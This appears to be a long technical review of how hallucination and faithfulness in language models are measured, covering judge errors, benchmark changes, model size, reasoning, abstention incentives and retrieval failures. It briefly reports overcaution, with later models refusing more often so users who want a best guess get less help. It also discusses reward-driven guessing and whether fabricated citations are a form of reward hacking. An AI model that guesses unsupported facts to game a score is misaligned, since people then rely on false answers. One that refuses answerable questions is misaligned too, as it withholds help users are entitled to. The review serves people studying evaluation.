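| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Observed error rate | 35% | 20% | 12.5% | 8.8% | 6.9% | 5.9% |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would probably think progress had nearly stopped by the fifth generation. False alarms matter less on tests that models often fail, such as FACTS version 2, where even the best models fail about a quarter of the tasks.

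A judge can also create a false trend if it makes more mistakes about one model than another. Suppose the older model has 2% true errors and the newer one has 1%, but the newer model's style raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 6%. The newer model then scores 6.7%, slightly worse than the older one, although it makes half as many errors. If a different model also had 2% true errors but its style lowered the false-alarm rate to 4%, it would score 5.5% and seem to be an improvement.

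### Correcting the score

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For the older model above, this gives 1.5 ÷ 75, or 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to automated judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of answers. Because these rates are estimates, they also widen the margin of error around the corrected score.

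The correction is of little use when the observed rate is close to the false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier that caught 61 of 70 true cases and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Any observed rate below 3.2% would give a negative corrected rate, which the researchers set to zero. But 3 out of 94 is compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%, so an observed rate of 4% could mean a true rate of zero or of more than 3%.

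Correcting the observed rate for the judge's errors also fails when the judge flags sound answers almost as often as bad ones, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models to judge 100 references, half of them invalid. Their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The only model above 50%, ERNIE, caught all the invalid references but also rejected 88% of the valid ones. With such a judge, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about eight points in the corrected rate.

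*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault in software agents that handle transactions. When a judge's sensitivity is this low, a score near zero is little evidence that faults are rare.

The most serious problem in comparing model generations is that the judge may be more accurate on one model than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen because it was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. A correction that assumed the judge erred equally on both models widened that gap to 33 points.

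Correcting each model separately with the same formula gave a margin of error too wide to be useful. Another method, which also used hand-labelled answers from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead. This was an unusually bad case, and the test didn't involve source documents. Still, an evaluator who measured a judge's error rates on last year's models can't assume they hold for this year's.

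### How good are the judges?

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a judge. If 2% of answers contain errors, a judge that approves everything is 98% accurate. Researchers therefore often use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad answers the judge catches and the share of good answers it passes, so guessing scores 50%.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested automated detectors on difficult cases. It used summaries by ten models from Vectara's leaderboard, choosing articles on which detectors often disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them experts in the field, marked the unsupported passages in 660 summaries. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and Vectara's own HHEM-2.1 had 56%. Both would probably score much higher on ordinary summaries, because *FaithBench* left out the easy cases.

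FaithJudge, the judge behind Vectara's second leaderboard, does better on the same material. It works from other summaries of the same article that people have already labeled. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that it caught 322 of 396 bad summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones (13%), for a balanced accuracy of 84%. Its underlying model, o3-mini, scored at most 69% without the labeled examples. However, people must first label several summaries of every article in the test.

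FaithJudge's false-alarm rate must be lower on its full leaderboard, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's total observed error rate there was only 6.26%. If the false-alarm rate were 5% for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1's true error rate would be 0.64 times GPT-4o's, instead of the observed 0.75, and the leaderboard would be understating the improvement.

*Averaging Bias* (2026) later checked judges on 492 sentences from summaries, which an annotator labelled without seeing the judges' verdicts. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark. The weakest disagreed on up to 29%. Even 10% is higher than the error rate that many tests are meant to measure.

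Many of these mistakes may be false alarms, raised because the checker was too strict or the search missed the relevant passage. *Peerify* (2026) examined 150 cases in which automated checkers had rejected claims that the source paper did support. In 91.3% of them, the checker had applied a stricter standard than its instructions intended or had not received the relevant passage. Few of the wrongful rejections came from bad reasoning about evidence the checker had seen.

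A judge that does well on artificial errors may do badly on real ones. *AtomCite* (2026) checked automatic labels for citations to particular pages of long documents. The labels differed from human judgments about 7% of the time on errors the researchers had planted, but 37% and 65% of the time on two sets of errors models had made themselves. The faulty labels had also reversed the ranking of two checking methods.

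A method that worked on old data can also fail on new data. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic citation check agreed with people on only 46% of a sample, partly because it couldn't tell an invented work from a real one missing from its databases. The researchers added a second judge for the citations that failed this check. They accepted the rest without review, which had worked on earlier data but failed on the new set.

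#### What do judges actually check?

A judge may also rely on a note about a document instead of reading the document. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet technical standards, which newer standards often replace. Judges had to notice when an answer cited a replaced standard. They saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both versions, and sometimes a line from a record of replacements. In 24 cases, Shah and colleagues removed the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

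| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors it had stopped catching, but false alarms also returned. A judge's sensitivity therefore depends on what else is in its prompt. If an evaluator adds a database lookup to help the judge, the measured error rate could fall because the judge misses more errors.

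#### Family preference

Some AI judges prefer answers from models made by the same company. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this with GPT and Claude judges, but not with Llama or Mistral. The bias was small, but about as large as the 0.02-point gap between the leading models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such preference in the three model families it tested. Those included Llama and Qwen but not GPT or Claude, so the two studies are compatible.

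Any bias judges have toward their own model family matters most when a test changes its judges. The original FACTS panel, for example, included an Anthropic judge, but version 2 has none. If each judge slightly favours its own family, Claude models lost a small advantage between versions that their rivals kept.

#### Disputed inferences

Suppose a model writes about the invented sleep trial, "The glasses seem to help only people who work at night." One rater might call this a fair reading because day-shift nurses showed no change, while another might call it unsupported because the trial tested only nurses.

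Bao and colleagues used two labels for borderline cases: "benign" for additions that the article didn't support but a reader would accept, and "questionable" for those people might disagree about. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between annotators was 0.75 on clear cases and 0.58 when questionable cases had their own category. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted additions in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models. When benign and questionable additions also counted, its rate rose to 84% and it fell to joint seventh.

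Existing human labels can also be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two older sets of labelled summaries. When GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the original label, two new adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on one set and 87% on the other. The adjudicators had read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. They also initially disagreed on 12% to 17% of the disputed summaries, so some cases may have no clear right answer.

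### Breaks in the series

When an evaluator changes a test, the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. When Vectara moved to harder articles in November 2025, the bunched scores of the leading models spread out again, so at least part of the earlier plateau probably came from the test being too easy. Because the spread changed, no single conversion factor could join the two series. To connect them, an evaluator would have to run many of the same models on both versions.

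A new prompt or judge can have the same effect even if the documents stay the same, as the change of FACTS judges showed.

The sources can change too. A correct citation to a technical standard can become wrong when a new standard replaces the old one. In a pilot by Shah and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also rejected 43 of 48 that had been correct on the date in question. Web pages also change, so a judge that opens a page months later may check the answer against different text from what the model used. Saving a copy of each page when the model answers would avoid this.

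#### Models that no longer exist

The obvious way to repair a broken series is to run the old models on the new test, but companies often withdraw old models. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, meaning one that outsiders can use only through the company's service. By June 2026:

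- 14,723 of the 20,575 papers (71.6%) used at least one version that its developer had marked for withdrawal or already withdrawn.
- 7,067 (34.3%) used at least one that the developer had already shut down.
- For 1,348, every such model had gone, so nobody could repeat that part of the work through an official service.

Biomedical research has the same problem. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in paper abstracts. In 41.6% of them, the model's retirement date fell before publication or within two years after it. The median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days.

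Model retirements affect several comparisons from earlier sections. Wolfrath and colleagues list 23 October 2026 as the planned retirement date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the two models in the longest comparison of invented references. All three Claude models in the study of overgeneralised medical summaries are no longer available. Researchers can still repeat that study's Llama comparison, because Meta lets anyone download those models.

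The models that judge answers can also become unavailable. Google and Anthropic retired Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2025. Both were on the original three-model FACTS judging panel, so nobody can now score a new model with that panel.

#### Raters who expect more

Human raters avoid some of these problems, but their standards can rise as models improve. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They used only models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It also rose among votes cast by the same person. Voters' preferences between the two models showed no trend in 2024, so voters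 had become stricter without changing their minds about which model was better.

Across the whole site, "both are bad" got 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The share stayed nearly flat even though Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from the end of the period would score 78% against one from the beginning. Voters judged answers in general, without a written standard. Trained annotators who check claims against a document may change their standards less, but rising standards could still hide progress in studies that journalists or doctors repeat every year.

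### How to tell a true plateau from a false one

Re-labelling a sample by hand is the most direct test. Suppose the judge from the start of this section assesses 10,000 answers from each of two models.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 200 | 100 |
| Answers flagged | 650 | 575 |
| Flagged answers with a real error | 160 | 80 |
| Errors the judge missed | 40 | 20 |

The number of flagged answers falls by only 12%, but raters who read them would find half as many real errors. The raters should also read a random sample of the answers that passed, in case the judge misses more errors from one model than the other. Mixing the two models' answers and hiding which model wrote each one would keep the raters' standard the same for both.

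Evaluators can also run old and new models together, with the same documents, prompt and judge. If the company has withdrawn the old model, they can re-mark its answers, provided someone kept them. Downloadable models don't change, so if one's score moves between two rounds, the test has changed. Chen and colleagues used unchanged models to adjust for the voters' rising standards, which cut the average drift from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

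Hard items need to be scored separately, because easy ones can hide progress on them. Suppose models always get 90% of the items right, and a newer model cuts errors on the other 10% from 20% to 10%. The true error rate across all items falls from 2% to 1%, but the rate measured by the judge falls from 6.5% to 5.75%. On the hard items alone, the rate measured by the same judge would fall much more clearly, from 20% to 12.5%. In practice, judges are often less accurate on hard items, so human graders should check at least some of them.

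If evaluators choose hard items by taking the ones the older model failed, the newer model will seem better even if it isn't, because some of the older model's failures were bad luck. Choosing items on which several detectors disagree, as Bao and colleagues did, reduces this problem. Evaluators should also remove faulty questions, since errors on those can persist however good the models become. If the newer model still makes as many hand-confirmed errors as the older one on the remaining hard items, the plateau is probably real.

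## Do larger models and longer reasoning make answers more faithful?

Larger models store more facts, and longer reasoning helps a model recall some of what it has stored. But neither size nor longer reasoning reliably keeps answers faithful to their sources. Post-training, when a developer teaches a model how to behave in conversation, seems to matter at least as much, because it strongly affects whether the model guesses when it is uncertain.

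Companies usually change a model's size, reasoning and post-training together, so the most useful studies compare models that differ only, or almost only, in one of these.

### How much more does a larger model remember?

In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models without search access for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service then looked for each reference in catalogues. Meta's Llama models give the clearest comparison by size.

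| Llama model | References fully verified | References not verified at all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 30% | 42% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 18% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 13% |

Most of the remaining references were partly right, for example citing a real paper with the wrong year. The smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, recalled almost nothing. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

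Smith and colleagues fitted a curve to 16 models from four families:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. For a topic with 10,000 works, the curve gives scores of 0.12, 0.37 and 0.72 for models with 8 billion, 80 billion and 800 billion parameters. Multiplying the number of parameters by 10 helps about as much as multiplying the number of works on the topic by 1,600.

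The curve explains about 60% of the variation, so training still matters a lot. Smith, one of the five authors, co-founded the checking service, but the other four ran the comparison with human reviewers. The service never passed a reference that the reviewers considered fake.

Smith and colleagues explain the pattern with an idea called superposition. A model stores many more facts than it has separate places for, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. Adding parameters reduces the interference, and a fact that comes up often in training leaves a stronger trace. The data fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

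Larger models mostly gain recall of obscure papers, because even small models can recall the famous ones. Among the real papers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model recalled, the median had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with just 32 works, compared with 0.90 on climate change.

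#### Estimating size from knowledge

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses the same relationship in reverse, to estimate the size of models when it is undisclosed. Li wrote a test of 1,400 questions, ranging from easy ones to ones about the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Among 93 models of known size, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

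Li argues that a model has to store arbitrary facts because it can't work them out. Specifying one founding year within a 500-year range takes about 9 bits, and earlier research suggests that models hold roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Better training methods can teach a small model to reason well, but they can't reduce the number of bits needed to store the year.

The size estimates are uncertain. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence, who re-ran the analysis, found that the code had replaced negative scores with zero, which inflated the results of small models. They also flagged about 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. After correcting for both problems, they got about 1.5 trillion. The estimate in Li's revised version is 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

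The link between size and recall held up under this criticism, and so did Li's finding that newer models were not measurably more accurate than older ones of the same size. Across 100 downloadable models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence fitted the first version's data in several other ways and also found no meaningful improvement over time. So when a new model recalls more obscure papers than the one it replaced, its extra size is a more likely reason than its release date.

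### What happens when memory and the document disagree?

Larger models store more facts, which helps them name real papers but can make them less faithful when they report what a single paper says. For example, a model asked to summarize the invented sleep trial might add that blue light suppresses melatonin, a hormone involved in sleep. That is true, but Pruett and Dunne never mentioned it.

A model's memory can also contradict the document. *ClashEval* (Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, 2024) tested six models on more than 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. Each question came with a passage, sometimes altered to give a false answer. Models often replaced a correct answer from memory with the false one from the passage, in some cases more than 60% of the time. They did this less often when the false answer was further from the truth and when they had been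 more confident in their original answer.

By the standard of grounded faithfulness, the model was right to adopt the false answer. Wu, Wu and Zou treat this as a mistake, and it is one for someone who wants the right drug dose.

The result on confidence suggests that larger models might depart from documents more often, because they have high confidence in more facts. But they may also be better at following an instruction to use only the document. *ClashEval* can't isolate the effect of size, because its models came from several companies and differed in many other ways.

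In the closest comparisons within one model family, the larger model did better. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini by about 11 points on version 2 of FACTS Grounding, and gpt-5.4 beat gpt-5.4-mini by about 15 points on supporting its claims with real quotations from medical guidelines. These pairs don't isolate size perfectly, since a company may train its small models differently. The tests also weren't designed to make documents contradict what models remember. Still, the results suggest that when models work from a document, any harm from a larger model's extra knowledge is usually smaller than the benefit of its other advantages.

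Some of that knowledge may even help. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, point out that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can search well. It probably needs the same understanding to read a specialist document.

### Does longer reasoning help?

In April 2025, OpenAI published an awkward result for its reasoning models on PersonQA, its closed-book test of facts about public figures.

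| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1, although it also got more questions right. OpenAI said o3 tends to make more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more incorrect ones.

The figures partly support that explanation. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. When o1 did answer, it was wrong 25% of the time (16 ÷ 63). If o3 had been wrong just as often when it answered, its hallucination rate would have been 23%, not 33%. The rest of the increase could be because o3 was less reliable or because the extra questions it attempted were harder.

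The rise in closed-book errors from o1 to o3 can't be an unavoidable effect of reasoning, because o1, o3 and o4-mini are all reasoning models and later reasoning models reversed the rise. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer closed-book errors than o4-mini, mainly because it abstained much more often.

#### The same model with reasoning on and off

The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate in models that let users switch it on and off. Li compared 30 pairs, each consisting of the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy in 18 pairs, and the average change across all 30 was a gain of 2.3 points. The effect ranged from a gain of 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li attributes most of the losses to models refusing more often when they reason.

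The gains were largest on moderately difficult questions and disappeared on the most obscure ones. Reasoning seems to help a model recall a fact it learned only weakly in training, but it can't supply one the model never learned. OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computing power on each answer, mostly scored only about one point higher than the ordinary versions.

On HalluHard, reasoning without search also cut the hallucination rates of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 by about a tenth, much less than search usually did.

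### Why do some reasoning models write less faithful summaries?

Reasoning should help most when all the necessary information is in the prompt. OpenAI's 2025 paper on why models hallucinate gives an example. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, was asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

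R1 and several other reasoning models had hallucination rates above 10% on Vectara's harder summary test, even though the document they were summarizing was in the prompt. There are at least three possible reasons, and the evidence for each is indirect.

One explanation is that these models infer too much. Training for reasoning rewards a model for connecting facts and drawing conclusions. That is useful when someone asks a model to compare two clauses in a contract, but Vectara's prompt forbids inference. A model might conclude from the sleep trial that the glasses work by protecting people from bright hospital lights, which is a sensible guess but isn't supported by the trial. GPT-5's results fit this explanation. It was among the models above 10% on Vectara's test, but it did far better than GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason, on the more varied requests in FACTS Grounding.

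Longer output could have the same effect, because more claims give a model more chances to make an error. OpenAI's remark about o3 supports this for closed-book questions. Length probably matters less for Vectara's summaries, because the prompt limits them to a fifth of the article's length. Counting errors per claim would show how much of the problem comes from length.

The third possibility is that training rewards don't depend on whether a model's claims are supported. Developers often train reasoning by giving a model many problems and reinforcing whatever led to a correct final answer. If the grader checks only that answer, the model isn't penalized for inventing a fact along the way. *ResearchMath-14K* suggests that models trained to use search may have developed a habit of citing, which would be a similar side effect. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check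 it because companies rarely publish the rewards they use.

Researchers could test the first two explanations by giving one model the same documents with reasoning on and off, and counting the unsupported inferences and total claims in its answers. Testing the third would require training two copies of a model with different rewards.

### Why does guessing pay?

Adam Kalai and three co-authors set out the broader argument about rewards in OpenAI's paper. They describe two separate causes of hallucination.

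The first arises when a model learns from a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Under the paper's assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes.

The second cause is test scoring, which lets those errors persist through post-training. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so a model trained to score well should always guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

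Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with confidence *p* then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.)

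| Confidence | Expected score from guessing, no penalty | Expected score from guessing, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Abstaining scores zero in both cases. With the penalty, a model that is 60% sure should say it doesn't know.

The argument also applies to models with search, because a model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing useful. It can even apply to tests of faithfulness such as FACTS Grounding, which fails vague answers as well as unsupported ones. If an answer would be too vague to pass without a certain detail, adding that detail can't lower the model's score, even when the document might not support it.

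The mathematics shows what a test rewards, but not how much developers train their models towards these particular tests. OpenAI cut errors sharply between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing, so a company can evidently train for caution anyway, though its models may score lower on some leaderboards.

### AA-Omniscience and the 86% hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 difficult closed-book questions in 42 subjects and instructs models to answer only if they are confident. It measures how readily models guess, not whether they are faithful to documents.

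Jackson and colleagues report three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't correct, including partly correct answers and abstentions. The overall index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer loses one point, so guessing is worthwhile when the model is more than 50% confident.

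The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes correct answers. Suppose a model has 68% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate. Out of 100 questions, it answers 68 correctly. It answers 70% of the other 32 incorrectly, so it gives about 22 wrong answers, not 70.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 50 questions right, gets 20 wrong and skips 30 has a rate of 40% (20 wrong ÷ 50 wrong or skipped). If its successor correctly answers 20 of the skipped questions and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 67% (20 wrong ÷ 30 wrong or skipped).

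Something similar happened between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The table combines launch results from Jackson and colleagues with spring 2026 results from *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. All the results are from version 1 of the test. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the index.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
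|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | about 49% | about 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 46% | 36% | about 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 55% | 50% | about 22% |

GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5, but it gave about a quarter fewer wrong answers because it answered more questions correctly. It still gave far more wrong answers than Opus 4.7, which answered fewer questions correctly but declined to answer more often.

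Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but it gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5. Haiku might be safer for someone who can look up what it doesn't know. Jackson and colleagues also found that a high score for general intelligence didn't reliably predict a low hallucination rate.

#### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell in September 2026, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Accuracy also rose by 4 points, so Astra must have given at least 44% fewer wrong answers than Sol, whatever Sol's accuracy was.

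Extra knowledge can't explain most of that. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same 57% accuracy as GPT-5.5, its wrong answers would have fallen from about 40 in every 100 questions to about 20. The 4-point gain in accuracy could account for at most four of the roughly 20 wrong answers that disappeared. Most of the rest must have become abstentions or partly correct answers. This suggests OpenAI changed how it trained the model to handle doubt, though the test can't show what the change was.

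Scores from before and after October 2026 aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 that month. It removed questions that were public or had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on the new version, with an index of 48. The index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together these can't exceed 100%, so at most 26% of the model's answers were wrong.

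The figures in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, are also for version 1.1. At their highest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra. If Astra's accuracy were 60%, about 24% of its answers would be wrong. GPT-6 Astra had a lower hallucination rate, 51%, but on a different version of the test, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's models have started guessing more again.

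Much lower rates may be possible. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's model reached that rate on version 1.1 while answering at least 45% of the questions correctly. If that is right, Gemini 4 Carbon almost always abstains when it doesn't know the answer. The figure is secondhand, though, and so far from OpenAI's results that it needs confirming.

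### Can developers train for faithfulness directly?

Training a model to abstain reduces false statements, but the model may also decline questions it could have answered correctly. On Li's test, accuracy fell from 73.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.6% for Opus 4.7 and 61.9% for Opus 4.8. Li thinks the drop comes mostly from more frequent refusals, not lost knowledge. A user who wants a best guess would find the later models less helpful.

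A model that is cautious when answering from memory isn't necessarily cautious when answering from documents, as Opus 4.8's weak result on HALC-Bench showed. To get a model to admit that a report lacks a figure, developers probably have to train it on examples of such admissions.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) goes further by giving the model very little to remember. It trains small models on anonymised text and compares them with ordinary versions of the same models. On one closed-book test, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 34.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 3.9% for the version trained on anonymised text.

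When the models answered from a supplied passage, the anonymised version's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were right. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 9.1 percentage points, compared with 12.8 for the ordinary version. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it was more confident in the right one about 78% of the time, versus 74% for the ordinary version. This could help a developer decide which answers to show and which to replace with "I don't know".

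These gains are modest, and better confidence doesn't necessarily mean fewer unsupported claims. The models in the closed-book comparison had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots. A model with almost no stored facts might also struggle with specialist documents that require background knowledge or use unexplained acronyms. But the experiment changes memory while keeping model size fixed, which comparisons between commercial models can't do.

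## How much does retrieval help, and where does the help stop?

A model with a search engine can answer questions about things it never learned. The gain is large for obscure or recent facts, but some 2026 tests found little or no gain on questions people ordinarily ask. When a model with search gets a simple question wrong, it has usually failed to find a good page, and only occasionally misread one. Search also exposes the model to pages that contain false information.

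### From question to citation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether blue-light glasses help nurses sleep, and the invented trial by Pruett and Dunne is somewhere on the web. A typical system takes seven steps to answer, and each step can introduce a different error.

| Step | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model writes search terms | It searches for "glasses sleep" and leaves out nurses |
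| Search | A search engine looks through its index of pages | The index doesn't include the trial |
| Ranking | The engine puts the results in order | Shops that sell the glasses come first |
| Selection | The model or other software chooses what to open | It settles for a two-line preview of the paper |
| Reading | The model works out what the text says | It takes the night-shift result to cover all nurses |
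| Writing | The model composes the answer | It adds a fact about melatonin from memory |
| Citing | The model attaches sources to its claims | It credits the trial with a claim from a shop's page |

In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test on fresh news, every model ran more searches than it opened pages, which suggests that models rely heavily on search previews and answer from them when they can. Citing is also a weak point. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a Washington University study in which the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of those unsupported claims had no citation.

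### Which step matters most?

Tests that supply the document, such as FACTS Grounding, measure only what happens after the search. For the whole system, the error rate depends on whether the search found the right text:

total error = P(found) × error when found + P(missed) × error when missed

Suppose the search finds the right text for 80% of questions, and the model gets 3% of those wrong and 40% of the rest. The total error rate is then 10.4% (0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.4). The table shows how three improvements would change that rate.

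| | Found | Error when found | Error when missed | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 3% | 40% | 10.4% |
| Halve the reading errors | 80% | 1.5% | 40% | 9.2% |
| Find more of the right pages | 95% | 3% | 40% | 4.9% |
| Abstain more when the search misses | 80% | 3% | 20% | 6.4% |

Halving reading errors would greatly improve a developer's results on a document test, but users of this product would hardly notice, because even perfect reading would leave an error rate of 8%. Better reading matters more as search improves. Once the system finds 95% of the right pages, halving reading errors cuts the total error rate from 4.9% to 3.4%, a much larger relative gain than before.

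A forecast for a product with search therefore needs separate estimates of how often the product finds the right text, how often it misreads that text, and how often it guesses when it finds nothing useful. The first is probably the hardest to predict from model releases, because it also depends on the search engine and on what people have published. *LiveNewsBench* compared its own search setup with those the model developers sell. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 16% higher with OpenAI's search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 42% lower with Anthropic's. The developers disclose too little about these services to explain the difference.

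#### A measured example

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) examines where searches go wrong. The paper's current results come from August 2026, when Kale asked four models 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, such as who now runs a company. The models decided whether to search, and could search at most twice.

Every answer given without a search was necessarily wrong. Two annotators reviewed a sample of failed searches and attributed each failure to a bad query, bad sources or a misreading of good sources. Combining their labels with the accuracy figures gives a rough breakdown for Claude Haiku 4.5.

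| Outcome | Out of 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 61 |
| Wrong, didn't search | 9 |
| Wrong, bad query | 12 |
| Wrong, bad sources | 14 |
| Wrong, misread good sources | 4 |

If Haiku had never misread a good source, its accuracy would have risen only from 61% to about 65%. Misreadings were also a small share of the other models' failed searches.

Kale also had ordinary software send every question to Google and give the models the titles and previews of the top two results. The same models did far better this way than when they controlled the search themselves.

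| Model | Accuracy with its own search | Accuracy with the Google setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | 68% | 88% |
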